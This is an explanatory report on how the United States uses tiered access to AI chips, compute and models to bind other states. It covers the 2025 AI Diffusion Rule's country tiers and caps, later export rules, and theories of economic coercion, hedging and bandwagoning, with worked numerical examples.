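# Tiered access to AI chips and models as a way to bind states to an AI leader

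## What the AI leader controls and what it means to bind a state

Under tiered access to AI chips and models, the state whose firms lead in AI supplies other states on terms that vary by country. Close allies may buy freely, rivals may buy little or nothing, and supply to most other countries depends on what the buyer's government or company agrees to do. The current leader is the United States, whose firms design most of the advanced chips used for AI, own most of the data centres that house them and train most of the strongest models. Since January 2025, two administrations have used that position to set conditions for other countries through country caps, licences, negotiated deals, export packages and, in June 2026, a sudden order on who could use a model. Supporters expect such conditions to draw other states into an American camp, while critics expect those states to look for other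 suppliers instead.

### The layers of supply

A state can get advanced AI in several forms. It can import chips and build its own data centres. It can rent computing capacity (compute, for short) in someone else's data centre, usually from a cloud company. It can obtain a model's weights, the numbers the model learns in training, and run the model on whatever machines it has. Or its officials, companies and citizens can use a model over the internet while it runs on the developer's servers. The supplier's leverage depends on how much it can take away afterwards, and how fast.

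Cutting off a state's chip supply weakens it slowly. Chips already in the buyer's data centre keep working whatever Washington decides, and a cut-off stops only new shipments and spare parts. The harm grows as those chips age and other buyers add new ones. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, an overview from a research group that tracks AI hardware, puts the median time between a leading chip's release and the last frontier model trained on it at 3.9 years. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), world AI compute has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022 and has reached the equivalent of 17.1 million Nvidia H100s, the chip analysts use as a common unit. At that pace, a state whose stock stopped growing today would hold less than a third of its former share of world compute after one year, and less than a tenth after two.

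A customer can lose rented compute much faster than chips it owns, because the provider keeps the machines. A customer that loses its account may still have its data, but it has to find compute elsewhere. Amazon, Microsoft and Google are the three largest cloud companies, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* rates them as almost certainly the three largest in AI as well. Even OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading American developers, rent most of the compute they use.

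Weights are the one thing nobody can recall. Anyone with a copy can run the model indefinitely, so the leading American developers keep the weights of their strongest models to themselves. Other developers publish theirs, and anyone may download and run these open-weight models. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) points out that Chinese companies such as Moonshot and Alibaba now lead in them. But having a copy gives no right to the next version, and the copy is useless without hardware. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. Stored at four bits each, the parameters alone would fill the memory of about eighteen H100s.

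The AI leader can cut off use of its models over the internet faster than any other form of access. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic to obtain licences before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person. The company could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everybody. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that a producing state can withdraw such access "in days, without notice, and without regard to alliances". By contrast, in November 2026, when the same department restricted data centres that serve Chinese firms, it gave existing operators 90 days to get a licence.

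### Who supplies it

Making an AI chip takes companies from several countries. Nvidia, the largest American designer, accounted for about half of all AI chips sold by the end of 2025 and over 66% of the computing capacity in use, by Epoch AI's count. Like Google, Amazon and AMD, it sends its designs to the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which manufactures nearly all of the world's AI chips. The fast memory inside each chip comes mostly from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. One Dutch company, ASML, builds the lithography machines that etch the finest features. China's Huawei is outside this supply chain because US controls restricted its access to TSMC. Its Ascend chips made up roughly 6% of the total in 2025.

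*Global Compute and National Security* (Egan 2025), a report for the Washington think tank CNAS, argues that the narrow chip supply chain is easier to police than ideas are. The Chinese developer DeepSeek released a model roughly equal to OpenAI's o1 a little more than four months after o1 appeared, and no export rule could have stopped the know-how from spreading. Chips, however, are physical objects made in a handful of factories. Most of those factories are in Taiwan and South Korea, so American control over chips depends on American law and allied cooperation as much as on American engineering.

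The finished chips are more concentrated than the factories. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports estimates, dated 27 October 2026 and based on customs records, that 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. All other countries share the remaining 18% or so.

National shares of AI compute change when chips are counted by owner instead of location. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*. Some of that compute is outside the United States. If Microsoft runs a data centre in Sweden, the chips count towards Sweden's share by location and America's by ownership. In a dispute, Sweden would have the building, but the US government would have authority over the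 company. Woodward and Rogoyski, drawing on a CNAS index, say that the United States and China control about 90% of the compute used to develop and run frontier systems.

The Chinese figure is the least certain of these because of smuggling. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents had reached China illegally by the end of 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total compute.

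### How US export control works

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the system. A sale may need a licence from BIS, depending on the item, its destination, who will use it and what for. Officials judge applications under a published policy of presumed approval, presumed denial or case-by-case review. Case-by-case review gives the government the most room to ask for something in return. A licence exception, written into the regulations, lets a seller who meets its conditions ship without applying. BIS can also approve a company in advance as a validated end user, so its suppliers don't need a licence for each shipment.

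American jurisdiction over goods continues after they leave the country. Sending a chip from one foreign country to another is a re-export, and giving it to a new user or putting it to a new use within the same country is an in-country transfer. Either may need a licence. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, requires a licence when an overseas data centre starts selling large amounts of compute to companies headquartered in China, even though no chip has moved. A separate licence requirement dating from November 2023, which BIS (2026) addressed in guidance of 31 May 2026, covers firms headquartered in China or another arms-embargoed country, even when their offices or data centres are elsewhere.

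Under the foreign direct product rule, US export controls can apply to a chip that TSMC makes in Taiwan and ships to Malaysia, even if it never touches American soil. The rule covers a product made abroad if it is the direct product of certain American technology or software, or if it comes from a plant whose major equipment is such a product. Advanced chip plants currently need American tools and design software, so their output qualifies. The version for AI chips, set out in BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule*, applies when a listed kind of item is going to a listed destination, and the listed destinations now cover the whole world. A major point in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Morrison Foerster, is that the November 2026 rule kept this worldwide scope while removing most of the rest of the January 2025 framework.

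The regulations measure chips by total processing performance, or TPP. For a given number format, TPP is

TPP = (trillions of operations per second) × (bit length of each operation),

and the highest result across formats is the one that counts. Nvidia's H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, and 989 × 16 is roughly 15,800. With 8-bit numbers it works about twice as fast, and the product comes out the same. That is the reason for multiplying by bit length: a designer cannot slip under a limit merely by quoting speed in a different format. TPP also adds up across chips, so a rule can cap a whole data centre or a whole country. The November 2026 control on data centres begins at 12 million TPP, which Morrison Foerster explain is an aggregate across linked sites. That is about 760 H100s.

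### Binding, bandwagoning and hedging

To bind a state, in the sense used here, is to make it costly for that state to leave the leader's camp or to deal with the leader's rival. Selling it chips does not do this alone. A government that buys from Nvidia this year and from Huawei next year, and pays no penalty for the change, depends on its suppliers without being bound to either. The cost has to come from somewhere: from a condition in the licence, from the expense of moving software and staff to another system, or from the prospect of losing future supply. (How large that cost must be, and when it backfires, is the subject of the theory of leverage in the next section.)

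Binding is something the leader does. International relations scholars use an older word, bandwagoning, for other states' choice to side with the stronger power, and they disagree about why states do it. In *The Origins of Alliances* (1987), Stephen Walt argued that states usually join together against whichever power most endangers them. He thought those that side with it instead are mostly weak and short of allies, and hope to be spared, though some also want a share of the spoils. Randall Schweller disagreed with this emphasis in "Bandwagoning for Profit" (1994), arguing that states often join the stronger side without being threatened, because they expect to gain from it.

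A state that joins for gain should stay as long as the gains continue and nobody offers better ones, but one that joins because it fears being cut off from chips has a lasting reason to make itself less vulnerable, even while it complies.

That second state is likely to hedge, which means taking what one power offers while keeping or building alternatives. A government might fill a data centre with Nvidia chips under an American licence, run a Chinese open-weight model on them and pay a local firm to design its own chip. Hedging and bandwagoning can look identical when an agreement is signed. Observers can tell them apart only by the state's later choices, above all what it buys when it has a real alternative.

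### Two aims in one rule

American officials have wanted chip controls both to keep China from getting or using advanced chips and to tie third states to the United States. They tend to state both goals together. In January 2025 the White House wrote that the world's AI should run "on American rails" and that adversaries should not be able to abuse it easily. The statement that BIS (2026) issued with the November 2026 rule, under a different president, combines the same two goals.

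One condition of access can both reduce the risk of leaks and bind the recipient to the AI leader. Carnegie Endowment's *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI's Global Spread* (2025) describes how G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates, got access to Nvidia chips after months of negotiation by selling its stakes in Chinese firms, removing its Huawei equipment and taking Microsoft as a partner. Removing the equipment made a leak to China less likely, and it also meant that G42 would have to rebuild its system to return to Huawei.

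A rough way to separate enforcement from binding is to ask whether a measure would still have a purpose if no chip could ever leak. Checks on who logs in to a data centre would have none, while an exclusivity condition, which requires the buyer to stop using the rival's technology, would keep a good part of its purpose. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips* records that BIS warned industry in May 2025 that using Huawei's Ascend chips risked violating US export controls. By this test the warning leans towards binding, because it made the rival's product riskier to buy and kept no American chip out of China, though officials could present it as enforcement. The November 2026 rule is more mixed. It requires licences for five countries on the ground that chips sent there may be diverted, but exempts American-owned companies in those countries if the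 exporter files reports. American operators may well be easier to supervise, but the exemption also gives them an advantage over local competitors.

The aims of keeping chips from China and binding other states conflict over quantity, because the first favors sending few chips to any country that might pass them on, while the second favors sending many before a rival can. The Carnegie Endowment describes the January 2025 rule as an attempt at a compromise, complicated by a further wish to keep physical control of the most capable systems with the United States and its closest allies, which limits what even friendly states may have. The United States has also been inconsistent in denying chips to China. According to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, President Trump said in December 2025 that approved Chinese customers could buy Nvidia's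 H200, a stronger relative of the H100, with 25% of the revenue going to the US government. A third state that Washington asks to turn away Chinese customers could fairly cite that decision in response.

### Main US steps, January 2025 to November 2026

- 13 January 2025: BIS issues the AI Diffusion Rule, with three tiers of countries; GAO, the audit office of Congress, gives 15 May as the main compliance date.
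- April 2025: The United States extends its chip controls to the H20, which Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market.
- 13 May 2025: BIS announces that it will rescind the Diffusion Rule and will not enforce it, and issues its warning about Ascend chips.
- May 2025: The Trump administration announces AI partnerships with the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia.
- 23 July 2025: President Trump orders the creation of the American AI Exports Program, to sell chips, models and services abroad as packages.
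- December 2025: President Trump announces that the H200 may go to approved customers in China.
- 12 December 2025: The United States and a first group of partners sign the Pax Silica declaration on AI supply chains.
- January 2026: BIS moves H200-class exports to China to case-by-case review.
- 31 May 2026: BIS issues guidance on the licence requirement for firms with headquarters in China, wherever they operate.
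- June 2026: The Commerce Department requires licences for foreign use of Anthropic's two most advanced models, and Anthropic withdraws them worldwide.
- 19 November 2026: BIS's rule on remote access takes effect, adds licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, and formally ends the Diffusion Rule.

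## How conditional access creates influence, and when it drives states away

### Dependence as a source of power

A state that sells something others need gains influence over them even if it never threatens anyone. The economist Albert Hirschman explained why in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945), a study shaped by Nazi Germany's trade with its smaller neighbours to the south-east. Any government can stop trade at its own border, so every trading state has some hold over its partners. That hold is stronger when a partner gains more from the trade and would find it slower and more painful to replace. By 1938 Germany accounted for more than half of Bulgaria's trade, and Bulgaria for less than 2% of Germany's, so a break would have ruined Bulgarian exporters while causing Germany little trouble.

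On this view, the more a customer gains from trade, the more it depends on its supplier. A supplier that offers better goods on better terms therefore gives its customers more to lose. For AI chips, the argument favours selling them cheaply and in quantity to the states that the leader wants to bind. Rationing chips limits what those states could lose, and so limits the leader's influence over them.

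Hirschman later decided that the book had neglected how the weaker state would react. In a 1978 essay, *Beyond asymmetry*, he pointed out that a large country has many concerns besides any one small partner, while the small country may think about the relationship all the time. The small country may therefore work harder to escape the relationship than the large one does to keep it.

### Chokepoints

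Hirschman analysed pairs of countries. *Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) describes how a state can also draw power from its place in a wider network. Newcomers to a network tend to connect to the member with the most connections, since the service is usually most useful there, and over time most of the traffic passes through a few hubs. Banks send payment instructions through the messaging service SWIFT for this reason, and a competitor would have to persuade many of them to move together. Businesses build hubs to save money, but a government with authority over one can use it to watch what passes through (which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect) or to shut others out (the chokepoint effect).

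To have both powers, a government needs the hub on its territory and domestic institutions that can give the hub orders. In finance, the United States and its allies had the institutions they needed to exclude a country from SWIFT, provided they agreed with each other. Farrell and Newman found that Washington could make American internet companies hand over information but had no institutions for ordering them to cut off another country. For AI chips, the foreign direct product rule provides the jurisdiction and BIS is the institution. The June 2026 order applied the same export control system to models.

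AI chips fit the theory less well than payment messages do. A bank joins SWIFT because other banks use it, but an Nvidia chip runs just as fast in a country that has no others. The American position depends largely on how hard the chips are to design and make, and to a lesser extent on the large amount of software written for Nvidia's products. Farrell and Newman exclude from their argument commodities that have many suppliers and need no shared infrastructure. If several countries learned to make comparable chips, chips would become more like these commodities and the chokepoint would weaken, even if American firms remained the largest sellers.

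### What the leader can demand

Even a state that controls a chokepoint can ask for only so much. Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026), in *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation*, express the limit as a participation constraint. In simplified form, a buyer accepts the terms of a hegemon (a dominant state that can withdraw supply) only if

V − T ≥ V°

Here V is what the buyer gets with the hegemon's supply, T is how much the buyer loses by meeting all the hegemon's demands, and V° is what the buyer would have if it refused and lost the supply (its outside option). The demands can include money, political concessions and limits on trade with others.

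Suppose access to the leader's AI is worth 100 to a state and the rival's offer is worth 60. The leader can then impose conditions that leave the state worse off by up to 40. If the conditions take away more than that, the state does better by accepting the rival's offer, however dependent on the leader it looks. The gap between the two values before any conditions measures the leader's power over the state.

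The leader can widen the gap by improving its own offer or by making the alternative worse. An exclusivity condition does the second. When a buyer gives up Huawei, Huawei loses revenue and engineers who know its chips, so its next offer to other states is weaker. Clayton and colleagues model a similar effect in financial services. A domestic payment system works better the more local banks use it. The hegemon's terms steer each bank away from that system, which leaves a worse fallback for any bank that later considers refusing the terms.

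No single bank takes account of the harm its choice does to the others. A companion paper, *The Targets of Geoeconomic Coercion* (2026), treats this as a reason to press companies instead of governments. A company will comply if the terms cover its own costs, while the hegemon also gets the wider benefit. G42's removal of its Huawei equipment may be an example, since the company had its own commercial reasons to agree and some of the damage to Huawei's prospects fell outside the deal. The hegemon loses part of that advantage when it presses a government, but a government can sometimes influence local firms that the hegemon cannot reach.

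### Why buyers reduce their dependence in advance

In the model of Clayton and colleagues, buyers' governments anticipate the hegemon's demands and act first, by taxing or subsidising what their own firms buy. The hegemon then makes each firm a take-it-or-leave-it offer. It demands the whole difference between the firm's value with access (V) and without it (V°), so the firm ends up no better off than if it had refused. The firm's government therefore tries only to raise V°. Any use of the hegemon's service lowers V° by taking business from the domestic service, so in the simplest version of the model, each government bans the hegemon's service and subsidises the domestic one.

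The outcome leaves everyone worse off than if there had been no coercion and no defences against it. The hegemon has no countries left to coerce, and the other countries lose a service that was better than their own. Each country's withdrawal also makes the common system less useful to those that remain, which gives them another reason to leave. Clayton and colleagues call this a "fragmentation doom loop".

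They describe full separation as an extreme result, and in their more general model buyers only tend toward it. The simple version also assumes that every country can produce a domestic substitute, but hardly any country could make an advanced AI chip, however large the subsidy. For most states, the alternatives are Chinese products and models that anyone can download. A state that wanted to depend less on Washington would more likely add a second foreign supplier than try to become self-sufficient, and that supplier might coerce it too.

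In the same model, if the hegemon can commit in advance to taking only a small enough fixed share of what the buyer gets from its supply, it ends up better off than it would with a free hand, because buyers no longer have a reason to shut it out. In the numbers above, a leader that takes the full 40 leaves the state with 60, the same as the rival offers. If the leader credibly limits itself to 10, the state keeps 90, which gives it a strong reason to stay and much less reason to spend money on alternatives. Clayton and colleagues interpret international organisations partly in this way, as rules that a dominant state accepts because they keep others in its system.

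The model also shows that even a modest alternative supplier can substantially weaken a hegemon's power over a buyer, because that power rises steeply as the hegemon's share of an input approaches 100%. In a standard formula from trade economics, losing a supplier with share s multiplies the effective cost of the input by 1/√(1 − s) if the buyer can substitute between suppliers with an elasticity of 3 (a moderate value, chosen for illustration). The cost rises 1.4-fold at a 50% share, 1.6-fold at 60%, 2.6-fold at 85%, and 4.5-fold at 95%. By this measure, going from 85% to 95% adds about eleven times as much leverage as going from 50% to 60%.

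Clayton and colleagues estimate that the coalition around the United States controls more than 80 or 90% of the financial services that many countries use, which helps to explain why Washington uses financial sanctions so often. Given Huawei's small share, American-designed AI chips are probably also in the range where a small loss of market share greatly reduces influence. A receiving state could therefore weaken the leader's hold considerably by getting just a tenth of its compute elsewhere, provided that tenth could grow or could carry the most important work in an emergency.

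### Why threats work better on friends

The size of a penalty does not fully predict whether a state gives in. In 1990 the United Nations imposed sanctions on Iraq that cost it about half its pre-war national product, but Iraq stayed in Kuwait until an army expelled it. In 1991 and 1992 the United States withheld $10 billion in loan guarantees from Israel, a much smaller penalty, and a new Israeli government agreed to freeze construction of new settlements. *The Sanctions Paradox* (Drezner, 1999) opens with these two cases and explains the different outcomes by what each side expected of the future.

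A government that expects many more disputes with the sender of a threat must consider that conceding now may weaken it in the next one and give it a reputation for yielding. A friendly government expects few such disputes, so it only has to weigh the harm from the penalty against the harm from the concession. Drezner predicts that a friend with much more to lose than the sender will concede a lot, and an adversary in the same position only a moderate amount. When the gap between the target's losses and the sender's is small, the sender will not bother to threaten a friend, but it will still threaten an adversary and gain little.

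Drezner tested this on Russia's dealings with the other former Soviet republics, all of them far weaker than Russia. Russia's allies conceded far more than its adversaries did. American pressure in Korea had similar results. South Korea gave up its nuclear weapons programme under quiet pressure, while North Korea made only limited concessions until Washington offered inducements.

Successful coercion is also hard to see. Drezner found that states press their allies more quietly than their adversaries. In *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion* (2003), he added that a target that would rather concede than suffer the penalty should concede as soon as it is threatened. Most successes should therefore come before anyone imposes a sanction, so studies that count only imposed sanctions will underestimate how well coercion works. The same problem applies to chip licences. If a government drops a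 Huawei contract after a private conversation with American officials, outsiders may never learn that the two were connected.

The theory seems to favour the United States, since most of the states that want its chips are on good terms with it. But Drezner's model takes expectations of conflict as given, and he acknowledges that disputes over sanctions might change those expectations. A friendly state that receives a new demand every year will begin to expect more, and then it has the same reasons to refuse as an adversary. He also found that American penalties on foreign companies often work until the companies' home governments intervene. Those governments are usually allies and can turn the matter into a trade dispute, and Washington has tended to back down when that happens.

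His findings on how states protect themselves suggest that pressure is unlikely to produce loyal followers. In the statistical record, virtually no threatened states drew closer to the sender to escape further threats, and few moved to the other side. Several former Soviet republics instead promoted international institutions that would integrate them with Russia while limiting its freedom to coerce them. They were asking Russia for the kind of self-restraint that also benefits the hegemon in Clayton and colleagues' model.

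### The threat and the promise

A condition on supply contains a threat and a promise. The leader has to convince the buyer that it will cut off supply if the buyer breaks the terms and won't if the buyer keeps them. *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* (Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro, 2021) argues that scholars have studied the threat at length but neglected the promise, which it calls an assurance. Without a credible assurance, the buyer has little reason to comply, since it may be cut off anyway.

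The numbers from the earlier example make this exact. Suppose that the leader's conditions cost the state 10. If the state takes the supply but breaks the conditions, it loses access with probability q. If it keeps them, it still loses access with probability p, the cut-off risk. Access is worth 100, so complying is worthwhile only if

100 × (q − p) > 10

and q must exceed p by more than 0.10. A leader could raise q from 0.30 to 0.50 and gain nothing in compliance if the same step raised p from 0.05 to 0.25. The difference would still be 0.25. Meanwhile the expected value of complying would have fallen from 85 to 65, barely above the rival's 60.

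Steps that raise q often do raise p. The political scientist Reid Pauly calls this the assurance dilemma in *Damned If They Do, Damned If They Don't* (2024), which uses the Iranian nuclear negotiations as its case. In the concluding chapter of a later book, *The Art of Coercion* (2025), he explains that whatever a coercer does to make its threats more severe and credible weakens its assurance that the target can avoid them. A licence that officials can revoke at their discretion works well against a buyer that cheats, but officials can also use it to demand something new from a buyer that has kept every term.

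Cebul and colleagues argue that power strengthens threats but can undermine assurances, and that a reputation for restraint helps to make assurances believable. A leader builds such a reputation slowly, by leaving available powers unused, and can lose it without meaning to coerce anyone. The June 2026 cut-off arose from concern about what two models could do in cyber attacks, and Woodward and Rogoyski note that users in allied countries had no contractual remedy. For a buyer, p should include the risk of accidents of American policy as well as deliberate bad faith.

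An assurance about supply also does not limit what the leader can demand later. A government may trust Washington never to cut it off without cause and still expect the list of causes to grow. The fragmentation model reflects this fear, since the hegemon ends up cutting nobody off but drives buyers away by taking everything it can.

### A worked example

The same invented numbers can illustrate when a state would align with the leader, hedge or leave, though only the pattern matters. The leader's supply is worth 100 to the state and the rival's is worth 60. Complying with the leader's conditions subtracts 10. Keeping a standby arrangement with the rival, which the state can switch to if the leader cuts it off, subtracts another 6. The cut-off risk, p, is the state's own estimate of the chance that it will lose access over the life of the investment despite complying.

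A state that aligns gives up 10 to meet the conditions. It receives 100 if supply continues and nothing if the leader cuts it off, so its expected payoff is 90 − 100p, where p is the probability of a cutoff. A state that hedges gives up 16 in total. It receives 100 if supply continues and 60 if it does not, so its expected payoff is 84 − 40p. A state that goes to the rival at the outset gets 60.

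| Cut-off risk p | Align | Hedge | Rival | Best choice | Best choice if the leader forbids hedging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 85 | 82 | 60 | Align | Align |
| 0.20 | 70 | 76 | 60 | Hedge | Align |
| 0.40 | 50 | 68 | 60 | Hedge | Rival |
| 0.70 | 20 | 56 | 60 | Rival | Rival |

The state aligns while p is below 0.10, hedges between 0.10 and 0.60, and leaves above 0.60. If the leader adds an exclusivity condition, the state can no longer hedge. It compares 90 − 100p with 60, so it aligns up to 0.30 and leaves above that. Of the states that would otherwise hedge, those with a p between 0.10 and 0.30 give up their standby supplier and align, while those between 0.30 and 0.60 go over to the rival.

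Whether the leader gains depends on how many states are in each group and how much worse a departure is for the leader than a hedge. If states' estimates were evenly spread, exclusivity would drive out three hedgers for every two it converted. If nearly all states trusted the leader fairly well, it would convert many hedgers and drive out few.

States begin to hedge when the risk reaches the cost of the standby arrangement divided by the value of the rival's supply, here 6/60, or 0.1. This threshold doesn't depend on the quality of the leader's product or the burden of its conditions. A better American chip therefore makes states less likely to leave but gives them no reason to drop the standby arrangement. A cheaper arrangement would lead them to hedge at a lower risk, such as 0.05 if it cost only 3. Open-weight models may have lowered this cost for one layer of AI, since a government can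 keep a copy for little more than the price of storage and some testing, though it still needs chips to run it.

The cut-off risk also tightens the participation constraint. Without that risk, a state would accept conditions costing up to 40. At a p of 0.20, a state with no standby will accept conditions costing at most 20, because it may lose the supply. If the leader lets the state hedge, that limit rises to 26. A leader that buyers do not fully trust can therefore ask for more of other things, such as inspections or limits on who may use a data centre, if it gives up exclusivity.

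If the value of the rival's supply rises from 60 to 80 and nothing else changes, hedging is worth 84 − 20p. The state now aligns only when p is below 0.075, hedges when p is between 0.075 and 0.20, and leaves when p is higher. If the leader demands exclusivity, the state can't hedge and leaves once p exceeds 0.10. The demand therefore makes states between 0.075 and 0.10 align but drives away those between 0.10 and 0.20. If states' estimates of p are evenly spread, four leave for each one that switches from hedging to aligning. The leader's product is no worse than before, but the rival's improvement has turned exclusivity from a fair gamble into a poor one.

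### What the example leaves out

Many states get military protection as well as technology from the United States. Suppose that a state going over to the rival would also lose protection worth 20. Leaving would then be worth 40 instead of 60, and the state would not leave at any level of risk, although it would still begin to hedge at 0.10. Under exclusivity, however, it would leave once p reached 0.50. A leader can therefore press its military allies harder over chips without losing them, as Drezner's theory would also suggest, but their staying would not show that they trusted its supply. The example also treats the rival's 60 as certain, although China might attach conditions or cut customers off itself.

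Switching suppliers also becomes more expensive the more a state uses its current one, so a state that aligned cautiously at first may hardly be able to afford to leave a few years later. A far-sighted government would take this into account at the start, and might pay for a backup even when the risk is too low to justify one under the simple calculation.

The example also describes a single decision, but the leader deals with many states over many years. When it cuts off one buyer, the others revise their estimates of p. A leader that wants to keep selling therefore has a reason to avoid cutoffs, and buyers who know this can trust it more. This argument is weaker when the officials who decide expect to leave office before the buyers' new suppliers are ready.

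A cut-off destroys a larger share of value at some layers of AI than at others. For a model used over the internet, the loss can be total, as in the original numbers, where hedging starts at a risk of 0.10. If a buyer that owned its chips lost only half the value of the leader's supply, aligning would be worth 90 − 50p, the state would align up to a risk of 0.60, and a standby supplier would never be worth its price. A prudent buyer therefore hedges first at the layer where the leader can do the most sudden damage.

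## Sorting countries into tiers: the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025

The *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule, set terms of access to American AI for every country. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued it with effect from 13 January 2025, a week before the Biden administration ended, and gave exporters until 15 May to comply. Before the rule, most states could buy AI chips without the US government's permission. The export controls of October 2022 applied to China, and a year later BIS extended them to other arms-embargoed countries and some others, including parts of the Middle East and Central Asia.

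Under the rule, a seller needed a licence to send an advanced AI chip to any destination, unless an exception applied. The requirement covered chips with a TPP of at least 4,800, less than a third of an H100's, and some weaker chips with high performance for their area. Officials would judge each application by the sensitivity of the destination, the amount of compute and the security measures the buyer agreed to. BIS justified the worldwide scope by pointing to Chinese companies that had bought chips through subsidiaries in countries without controls.

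Most of the rule consisted of exceptions to this requirement. Some depended on the product or its use. Sellers could ship powerful chips designed for uses outside data centres, such as gaming, to nearly every country without a licence. To avoid disrupting the supply chain, the rule also let private companies receive chips to develop, manufacture or store them. The exceptions that mattered most for diplomacy depended on where the chips would go and where the buyer's ultimate parent company was headquartered.

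### Who was in which tier

Analysts describe the result as three tiers of countries. The top tier consisted of 18 allies and partners, listed in the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Supplement No. 5 to Part 740*: Britain, Ireland, France, Germany, Spain, Italy, the Netherlands, Belgium, Denmark, Sweden, Norway, Finland, Canada, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia and New Zealand. Companies from these countries or the United States could receive unlimited chips in any of them without a licence. Each buyer had to certify once that it would not pass the chips to companies from outside the group, or rent them out to such companies for training the most advanced models. The seller had to send that certificate to BIS when the buyer's purchases reached 253 million TPP, or about 16,000 H100s.

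The bottom tier consisted of Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo. *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, a summary by the law firm Perkins Coie, lists China, Russia, Iran and North Korea among them, as well as Cambodia, Iraq, Lebanon and Nicaragua. The rule did not change their position. BIS would normally refuse any license application for these countries, or for a company headquartered in one, wherever that company operated.

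Every other country was in the middle tier. Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export*, an entry in a database of technology regulation, puts the number at about 120, though subtracting the other two groups from the 193 UN members leaves roughly 150. The middle tier included 19 of the 32 NATO members and 17 of the 27 EU members, among them Poland, Austria, Greece, Portugal and the three Baltic states. Israel, India, Singapore, Switzerland, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates faced the same default limits as Yemen.

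BIS gave two general criteria for the top tier. A government had to have taken steps to stop chips leaking, and companies there had to be likely to use AI to advance interests shared with the United States. BIS did not explain why particular countries failed to meet these criteria. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, infers that India was left out because of its tradition of nonalignment, Switzerland because of its neutrality, and the Gulf monarchies because they stood outside Western intelligence-sharing. The United States had friendly relations with much of eastern Europe and Southeast Asia, but apparently saw a risk that chips would leak from there. On this reading, even a military ally needed export enforcement similar to America's to reach the top tier.

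The middle tier reduced some countries' access to chips and improved others'. Poland and Malaysia, which had been able to buy chips freely, now faced a limit. The Emirates had needed a licence for every purchase and, as CSIS points out, gained ways to get chips without case-by-case negotiation.

### The country cap and its exceptions

BIS would normally approve licences for a middle-tier country until the chips it had licensed there reached 790 million TPP, or about 50,000 H100s, and would then refuse further applications. This allowance covered 2025 to 2027 as a whole, so a country that used it up in the first year would get no more under it until 2028 at the earliest. Chips exported before 2025 did not count, and chips that broke or left the country stopped counting. Each application needed a firm purchase order, which made it harder to reserve part of the allowance without a real order.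 Licences would generally last one year instead of four.

A government could get its cap raised by up to 100%, to 1.58 billion TPP, by assuring the United States that it would protect the chips in line with American security interests. The rule gave no further detail on these assurances, so their content was open to negotiation. BIS published a list for governments that had given them, but the list had no entries when it was published.

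Small orders were exempt from the cap. Any buyer outside the arms-embargoed group could receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year, about 1,700 H100s, without a licence. The seller had to ship directly to the buyer and notify BIS. The limit applied to the ultimate parent company, so a firm could not increase its allowance by creating subsidiaries. But thirty unrelated buyers at their limit could import more in one year than the country cap allowed in three. The exception shows that BIS was trying to prevent large clusters able to train the most advanced models. Universities and companies with a few hundred chips each posed little risk of building one.

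CSIS argues that the caps would shrink in practice as chips improved. By its conversion, an allowance of 50,000 H100s would cover about 22,000 of Nvidia's B200s, or 13,000 of the later GB300s. The cap limited total processing power, so fewer but faster chips would provide the same amount. But the country's share of the world total would shrink, because the cap stayed fixed for three years while other countries kept building.

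### Validated end users and where compute could sit

Companies that wanted more chips could apply for advance approval as validated end users. Chips sent to approved companies did not count against the host country's cap. One version of the approval was for companies from the United States and the top tier, and the other was meant mainly for companies from everywhere else.

**Universal status** was for American and top-tier companies. One approval let a company build data centres anywhere outside the arms-embargoed group, subject to limits on where it put its compute:

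- no more than 25% of its total outside the United States and the 18 favoured countries;
- no more than 7% in any single middle-tier country;
- for American companies, at least half in the United States.

Because these limits were percentages, a company that built more at home could also build more abroad. An American company that wanted to place 100,000 H100s in one middle-tier country would need about 1.43 million in total, with at least 714,000 of them in the United States. The largest companies, those with more than about 710,000 H100-equivalents, could still put over 50,000 in one middle-tier country, which was more than the country could buy for itself.

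The limits did not require the industry as a whole to change much. CSIS, using figures from the research firm SemiAnalysis, found that over half of AI data-centre capacity was already in the United States, and more than three quarters was in the United States and the favoured countries together. But the limits threatened companies that had concentrated on one place, such as Oracle, whose planned $6.5 billion investment in Malaysia would probably have taken it above the 7% limit.

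A company needed a separate approval for **National status** in each country it operated in. In early 2025, each approved company could have up to 633 million TPP installed in that country, or about 40,000 H100s. The limit then rose each quarter, to about 100,000 H100s at the end of 2025, 270,000 at the end of 2026 and 320,000 in 2027. BIS set these limits to keep each company about twelve months, or one generation, behind the cluster size needed for the most advanced models. Several companies could hold the status in the same country, each with its own limit.

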